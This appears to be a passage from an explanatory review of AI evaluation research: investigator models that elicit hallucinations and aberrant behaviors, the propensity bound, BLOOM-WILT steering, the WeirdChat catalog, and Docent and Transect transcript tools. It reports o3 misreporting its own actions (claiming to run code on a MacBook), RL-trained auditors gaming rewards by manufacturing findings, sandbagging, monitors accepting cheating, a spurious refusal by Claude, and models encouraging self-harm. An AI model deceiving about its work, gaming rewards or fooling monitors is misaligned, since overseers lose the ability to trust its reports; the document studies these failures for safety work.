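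Li and colleagues tried this on two kinds of behavior. For hallucinations, they took wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and made 3,600 rubrics for checking whether a response supported a particular wrong answer. For what they call aberrant behaviors, they had GPT-4o extract descriptions of symptoms from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which gave 3,804 rubrics. The target was the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B. The figures are the share of rubrics for which at least one of 25 prompts succeeded.

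| Investigator | Hallucinations | Aberrant behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| DPO | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| All rounds combined | 85.2% | 80.7% |

Reinforcement improves slightly on supervised training. Sampling error on each hallucination figure is at least 0.6 percentage points, so the gain of 3.5 points is probably real. For aberrant behaviors, the later rounds improve on DPO by only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. They may add so little partly because the researchers set λ to only 0.1 in these tests, which penalizes old strategies much less than in the string experiment. The researchers also found that using 75 prompts, 25 from each of three rounds, raised the hallucination figure to 93%. They take this as a sign that different strategies suit different rubrics. That may be right, but the paper doesn't report a result for 75 prompts from DPO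 alone, and three times as many attempts would help any method.

### What an 85% success rate means

The 85% "hallucination rate" in the paper's abstract is the share of misconceptions that 25 attempts could bring out. The share of false responses could be far lower. If every prompt had the same independent chance of working, a chance of about 7% would be enough to reach 85% in 25 attempts. The prompts also come from a model trained to cause the behavior, so the figure doesn't indicate how often ordinary users would see it. Transluce studied that frequency, the behavior's propensity, in later work.

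Some of the successes are also weak examples of hallucination. In one of the clearer examples, the rubric is the myth that red angers bulls. The investigator's prompt asks about the visual and auditory cues that matadors use, without mentioning the myth, and the target makes a real error by replying that the cape's color and movement stimulate the bull to charge. In a weaker example, the rubric is the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The prompt is a first-person horror story, which the target continues by describing an enzyme in the vampire's saliva that alters the victim's DNA. The response supports the false claim, as the rubric requires, but a person asked to continue the story might well write the same thing.

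This problem is more severe for the aberrant behaviors. The paper was partly a response to chatbots like Sydney, whose users had not asked for such behavior. But the sample prompts for this test concern a person who can't throw anything away, and most of them tell the target to rewrite a passage, in two cases explicitly from such a person's perspective. If a model complies, that shows it can write the character, but not whether it would ever adopt that character without being asked. The latter matters more to anyone who, like Johnson, wants to know how personas arise.

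The judge is another weak point. During training, the same Llama model served as both target and judge, although GPT-4o mini decided which attempts counted as successes for aberrant behaviors. This overlap may do less harm than expected for the hallucination rubrics, because the judge only has to decide whether a response supports a claim, which doesn't require knowing that the claim is false. The larger danger is that DPO rewards whatever gets a high score, including responses that the judge misreads. Li and colleagues saw some cases of this and list it as the method's main limitation.

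Later work suggests that they were right to worry. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to question a target over many turns and report any hidden behavior. When the reward was a single score for each investigation, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Rewards were harder to exploit when a judge compared two investigations of the same target. The researchers also had to include targets with no hidden behavior, or the auditors raised too many false alarms. With both changes, an auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

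Those auditors can also follow up on what a target says. The investigators in the 2025 paper write only one prompt, so they can't find a behavior that emerges only over a long conversation. Li and colleagues say the next step is multi-turn investigators that use tools.

The target, Llama-3.1 8B, was small even when the paper came out, and by late 2026 it is several generations old. On standard tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, the investigators succeeded on nearly every item against it, but prompts developed against it worked much less often on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To train against a new target directly, researchers need the probability it assigns to a chosen string. They can compute this for any model whose weights are public, but companies usually don't provide it for their private models.

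### Exact strings again, in 2026

On August 19, 2026, Transluce returned to the simpler form of the problem in the report *Scaling Laws for Exact String Elicitation*. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computation spent on it. The 2025 paper included little on scaling beyond a comparison of investigators with one billion and eight billion parameters, in which the smaller ones did surprisingly well.

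Transluce lists the new report under its program for training models to oversee other models. That program has more ambitious aims than finding prompts. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes treating any well-defined question about a model's behavior as a problem of Bayesian inference. The investigator already solves one such problem when it infers a prompt from a response. In Steinhardt's version, a short Python program runs an experiment on the model, and an assistant learns to predict some of the program's outputs from the others.

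One of his examples is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on purpose when it is being evaluated. The program gives the model the same tasks with and without a label that marks them as a safety test, has a judge model rate the skill shown in the answers, and computes the difference in ratings. The assistant has to name a kind of task for which the difference is large, and anyone can check its answer by running the program. Steinhardt expects this to provide training data that can never be wrong, because the correct answer is defined as whatever the program outputs. But this program's output depends on the judge's ratings, so it would count as correct even where the judge had misread the answers.

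## How are rare behaviors measured and the records of AI agents read?

An investigator that gets a model to endorse a myth has shown that some prompt works, but not how often users will run into the problem. That depends on how often people write such prompts and how often the prompts bring out the behavior. If one conversation in a million contains such a prompt, and the prompt brings out the behavior in 1% of responses, users will see it about once in 100 million conversations.

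In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can look safe in a small test and still reveal dangerous information once it is widely used. If one response in a million is dangerous, a test of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of finding nothing, while a billion responses will contain about a thousand dangerous ones. Their method estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a given behavior, then uses the highest of those probabilities to forecast what will happen over far more queries. These probabilities can be so small that estimating them by counting bad responses is slow.

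### A lower bound on propensity

In June 2025, Transluce published *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, which introduced the propensity bound, or PRBO. This is a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses fit a description in ordinary language. Researchers compute it by sampling from a proposal, a second model that shows the behavior more readily than the target does, and then correcting for the difference. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which credits the bound to Neil Chowdhury and colleagues, describes it as a judge's score plus a correction. For a response *y* that the proposal writes to a prompt *x*, that gives

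S(*x*, *y*) + log p(*y* | *x*) − log q(*y* | *x*)

Here S is the judge model's score, p is the target's probability and q is now the proposal's probability. The PRBO is the average of this quantity over the proposal's responses.

To see why the PRBO is a lower bound, let S be zero when a response fully shows the behavior and a large negative number when it doesn't. Then e^S is 1 or nearly 0, and its average over the target's own responses is the rate of the behavior. Researchers can get the same average from the proposal's responses by weighting each one by p/q to correct for the proposal's bias. The PRBO takes the logarithm of each weighted score before averaging. An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the PRBO can understate the rate but can't overstate it.

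Suppose the target shows a behavior in one of every 1,000 responses to some prompt. The ideal proposal would produce only those responses, in the same proportions as the target. Each would be 1,000 times as probable under the proposal as under the target, so the PRBO would be log(1/1,000), the log of the behavior's true rate. A worse proposal might always produce the same one of those responses, which the target gives once in 10,000 attempts. The PRBO would then be log(1/10,000), which is too low but still a valid lower bound.

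A high PRBO is informative, provided the judge is right and the sample is large enough. A low PRBO could mean that the behavior is rare or that the proposal was poor, so developers can't use it to certify that a model is safe.

The bound is also useful for training investigators. If a behavior appears once in a million responses, sampling from the target will almost never produce it, so the samples can't show an investigator's training process which prompts are better. With the PRBO as the reward, a prompt that raises the probability to one in 100,000 scores higher, even if no sampled response has shown the behavior. Transluce used reinforcement learning with this reward to train investigators to write realistic prompts, whereas Li and colleagues had used DPO.

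The targets were the open-weight models Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to Transluce's summary on *3b1b Talent*, the recruiting page of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, the investigators found previously unknown behaviors, including models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. That is a worse failure than continuing a vampire story, because nobody had asked for it. Turning the bound into a frequency among users would also require knowing how often people write similar prompts.

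### Steering the response

*BLOOM-WILT*, a 2026 paper supervised by Edoardo Manino, also uses a steered version of the target, but for a different purpose. It argues that developers need examples more than probabilities, since they can study a bad transcript to find its cause or use it as training data.

BLOOM-WILT extends *Bloom*, a tool from Anthropic (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) in which an auditor model turns a short description of a behavior into test scenarios, plays the user in each one and scores the resulting conversations. BLOOM-WILT changes the conversation step in two ways. First, the auditor has several conversations per scenario and revises its strategy after seeing how the earlier ones scored. Second, a technique called LogitTilt steers the target model's replies. For each token, the program runs the target once as normal and once with instructions to show the behavior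 and an opening phrase that commits it to doing so. It then samples from a mixture of the two sets of probabilities that favors tokens likely under both, and excludes tokens whose probability in the normal run is too low.

The table shows the results for encouragement of self-harm in Qwen3.5-4B, a small Chinese model. The behavior score is a judge's rating from 0 to 10, converted to a percentage and averaged over 100 scenarios. The last column is the average probability that the unmodified target gives to each token of the response.

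| Method | Behavior score | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, one attempt | 23.5% | 50.4% |
| Bloom, best of several | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Revised strategy only | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| LogitTilt only | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Both (BLOOM-WILT) | 100.0% | 56.0% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from steering the replies. The full method beat Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations of four models and eight behaviors.

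The 100% does not measure the target's propensity, because steering helped produce those replies. The token probabilities show that the replies look plausible one word at a time, but the small effects of steering compound. If steering makes each token only 5% more probable, a 200-token reply becomes about 17,000 times as probable. The PRBO subtracts this factor, but BLOOM-WILT's two scores do not account for it. BLOOM-WILT is therefore a good way to collect examples, but a developer would still have to measure separately how often they occur without steering.

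All four of its targets are small, with three or four billion parameters. The paper also warns that some scenarios are contrived, so a capable model might realize it is being tested and behave differently. Steering fails if the target refuses even when told to misbehave, as may have happened with Gemma-4-E4B on self-harm.

### Counting fresh responses

WeirdChat, the catalog of odd behaviors that Johnson co-wrote, measures rates more directly. Chowdhury and colleagues searched for single prompts that bring out strange or harmful behavior in six models with public weights. One method gradually evolves prompts toward a behavior using access to the model's internals, and the other generates and tests prompts in bulk without that access. They grouped similar successful prompts into more than 1,300 patterns, then sampled many new responses from the unmodified model to estimate how often each pattern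 produces the behavior.

The new samples are important because a researcher who tries thousands of prompts once each and keeps the ones that work will keep many flukes. Including the original success in a prompt's rate would make the rate too high.

In one of the catalog's examples, a user who has spent three hours scrubbing kitchen tiles asks for a good grout cleaner. The model, Inkling, recommends baking soda and hydrogen peroxide, then makes a sexual advance. This is closer to what a propensity study should find than the results of the 2025 rubric tests, because a person might really type the prompt. Other researchers can use the catalog's over 175,000 annotated transcripts to look for causes of misbehavior, but they can't use them to calculate any model's overall rate of it, since the prompts come from a search for bad results.

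### o3's imaginary laptop

In some of the WeirdChat behaviors, a model makes false statements about its own actions. Transluce had studied such statements by OpenAI's reasoning model o3, including false claims to have run code, in *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, published on April 16, 2025. Johnson took part in the work and calls it "our o3 investigations".

On the day it came out, Johnson shared a follow-up example on X. o3 had told a user that it was using a MacBook, and the user asked for details. ChatGPT displays a summary of the hidden reasoning o3 produced before answering. According to that summary, o3 had no real laptop, could describe the specifications of an Apple M2 Pro in general terms, and needed to make clear that it was "just simulating this setup". The answer gave the specifications without this disclaimer and described a 2023 MacBook Pro as the machine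 on which o3 usually tests short Python programs.

Johnson called this "pretty striking". If the summary is accurate, the correct information was available to the model moments before it gave the false answer, so the error is hard to explain as ignorance. But a summary can misstate the model's reasoning, and one conversation can't show how often o3 departs from its own plans.

The example does show why a model's account of its work is a poor substitute for a record of it. If an agent reports that it ran some code, a reviewer can check the transcript for the matching tool call.

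### How Docent works

Transcripts are slow to read. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a typical benchmark produces hundreds of transcripts. In March 2025, Transluce released Docent, a tool that uses language models to do much of the reading. The launch report lists four authors, and Johnson is not one of them. Transluce signs later posts about the tool "The Docent Team".

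A user uploads text transcripts from one or more agents, along with information such as each run's score, and asks a question in ordinary language. In the original version, a language model searched every transcript for matches and wrote a short description of each match. A large model then proposed categories for the descriptions, and a smaller one sorted them. Transluce no longer recommends that workflow. Its *Analysis Plans* describes the current one, in which a coding agent writes a sequence of queries and readings. A query is ordinary database code that can, for example, select all the failed runs. In a reading, a language model answers a question about each selected transcript, and a later reading can group the answers.

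For a vague behavior such as cheating, the user also needs a definition. Transluce co-founder Sarah Schwettmann says in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that even people have trouble agreeing on what counts as sycophancy. Transluce provides tools that turn a vague term into a detailed procedure for a judge model to follow, and lets people label individual runs themselves.

In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tried Docent on InterCode, a set of beginner hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. GPT-4o solved 68.6% of them. When the team asked Docent why the agent got stuck, one large group of failures involved missing software. They installed the missing packages and turned on internet access, and the success rate rose to 78%. That left 11 exercises that GPT-4o never solved in five attempts. The researchers checked these by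 hand and found that four were broken. In one, the official answer was the owner of an internet address that had since changed hands.

GPT-4o then solved five of the other seven after the team used Docent to go back to an earlier point in a run, add a small hint or correction and let the agent continue. The same feature can test an explanation of an agent's behavior. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will help with harmful tasks, Claude tried to open a file that did not exist. The error message included a folder named "harmful_tools", and Claude then refused to plagiarize a short story. When the researchers removed the word "harmful" from the message and resumed the run, Claude no longer refused. The original refusal probably depended on a clue that no real user would supply, though without the experiment it would have looked like evidence of good behavior.

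### Why GPT-5.1 Codex trailed its predecessor

The clearest example of Docent in use, from February 2026, concerns Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models carry out complex tasks on a computer's command line. On the official leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9% and the older GPT-5 Codex scored 43.4%, although both used the same surrounding software. When Transluce ran the test itself, the newer model trailed by 11.4 points.

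In Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), a coding agent wrote a script that paired each failed run by GPT-5 Codex or GPT-5.1 Codex with a successful run by the other model on the same task. A judge model read more than 100 of these pairs and wrote a paragraph on the cause of each failure. Docent then summarized the differences across tasks. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file while writing to it. GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time during long operations, such as training a model or cracking a password.

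At that point, the explanation rested only on a pattern in paragraphs that a language model had written. The team then checked it with a database query, which does not depend on a judge's reading. GPT-5.1 Codex had timed out in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex led by 7 points. The analysis took under an hour.

The difference in timeouts is large enough to account for the gap. If every run that times out fails, the share of runs in which GPT-5 Codex can succeed is 20 percentage points higher than the other model's. If both models succeed in 57% of the runs they finish, this difference alone puts GPT-5 Codex 11.4 points ahead.

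The 7-point lead is weaker evidence, because dropping the tasks with timeouts also drops many of the slow ones. GPT-5.1 Codex may be better at quick tasks without being better at long ones. Transluce concludes that the regression probably comes from timeouts and "not performance", but a user waiting for the result may well consider speed part of performance. However, the test's instructions never mention a time limit, so neither model had a reason to choose faster methods. Running both models again with more time, or with the limit stated, would settle much of this.

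### When the judge is wrong

A query can check for timeouts, but most behaviors have no database column, so a judge model has to identify them. When a behavior is rare, even an accurate judge can greatly overestimate how often it occurs. If a behavior appears in 100 of 100,000 transcripts, and a judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts, it will flag 1,099 in total, and the measured rate will be about 11 times the true rate.

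As with the 2025 investigators, automated search makes this worse by exploiting the judge's mistakes. An early WeirdChat judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm. In response, Chowdhury and colleagues had people review and label the transcripts the search had found. A language model revised the rubric wherever the judge disagreed with a person, and they repeated this until the judge consistently matched the human labels. The final rubrics are series of yes-or-no questions, which leave less to the judge's discretion than a general description does. The review process is a sensible way to remove false alarms, but it's less good at finding misses, because people reviewed transcripts that the search had already picked out. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models under study.

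Judges can also accept an agent's explanations too readily. *Hodoscope*, which presents a tool for human review of agents' actions, reports that monitoring models often accepted cheating when the agent gave a sophisticated justification. It suggests that this may be because agents and monitors go through similar training. If so, agreement between two judges is weaker evidence that their scores are right. The two models that scored BLOOM-WILT's transcripts agreed almost perfectly, but they could have made the same mistakes. Agreement with people is better evidence, and Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation between Bloom's scores and their own labels.

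The coding agents that now write Docent's analyses add another source of error. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that these agents may misread data or cherry-pick examples, and that the final report won't reveal it. Transluce's solution is to show every query and reading on a web page, with inputs and outputs. A person still has to check each step there before trusting the conclusion.

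The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Transect, a tool for the same problem, in October 2026. AISI's *Transect* (2026) explains that judges' labels "can be wrong or misleading", so reviewers need to see both the supporting passages and how the analysis was done. Docent is mostly for asking questions across many runs, whereas Transect shows one long run on a timeline, with the agent's actions, token use, any helper agents' work and the judge's labels side by side. A reviewer can trace each label back to its source in the transcript.

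Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, also worry that evaluators who can freely change the judge, the prompt and the list of behaviors may keep adjusting them until an interesting pattern appears, and that readers won't be able to tell. Transect therefore stores the task description and the list of behaviors in a reusable file, separate from the choice of judge. Another team can apply the same definitions with a different judge and see whether the result holds.

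They demonstrate the tool on a test of AI research ability in which a group of agents generated almost 13 million tokens. According to the labels, the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and writing the manuscript, and made little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses. A final score would not have revealed this. However, the labels are a judge's interpretation, and agents that worked out their hypotheses in passing while running experiments might get the same labels, so a careful reviewer would check some of them against the transcript before accepting the finding.
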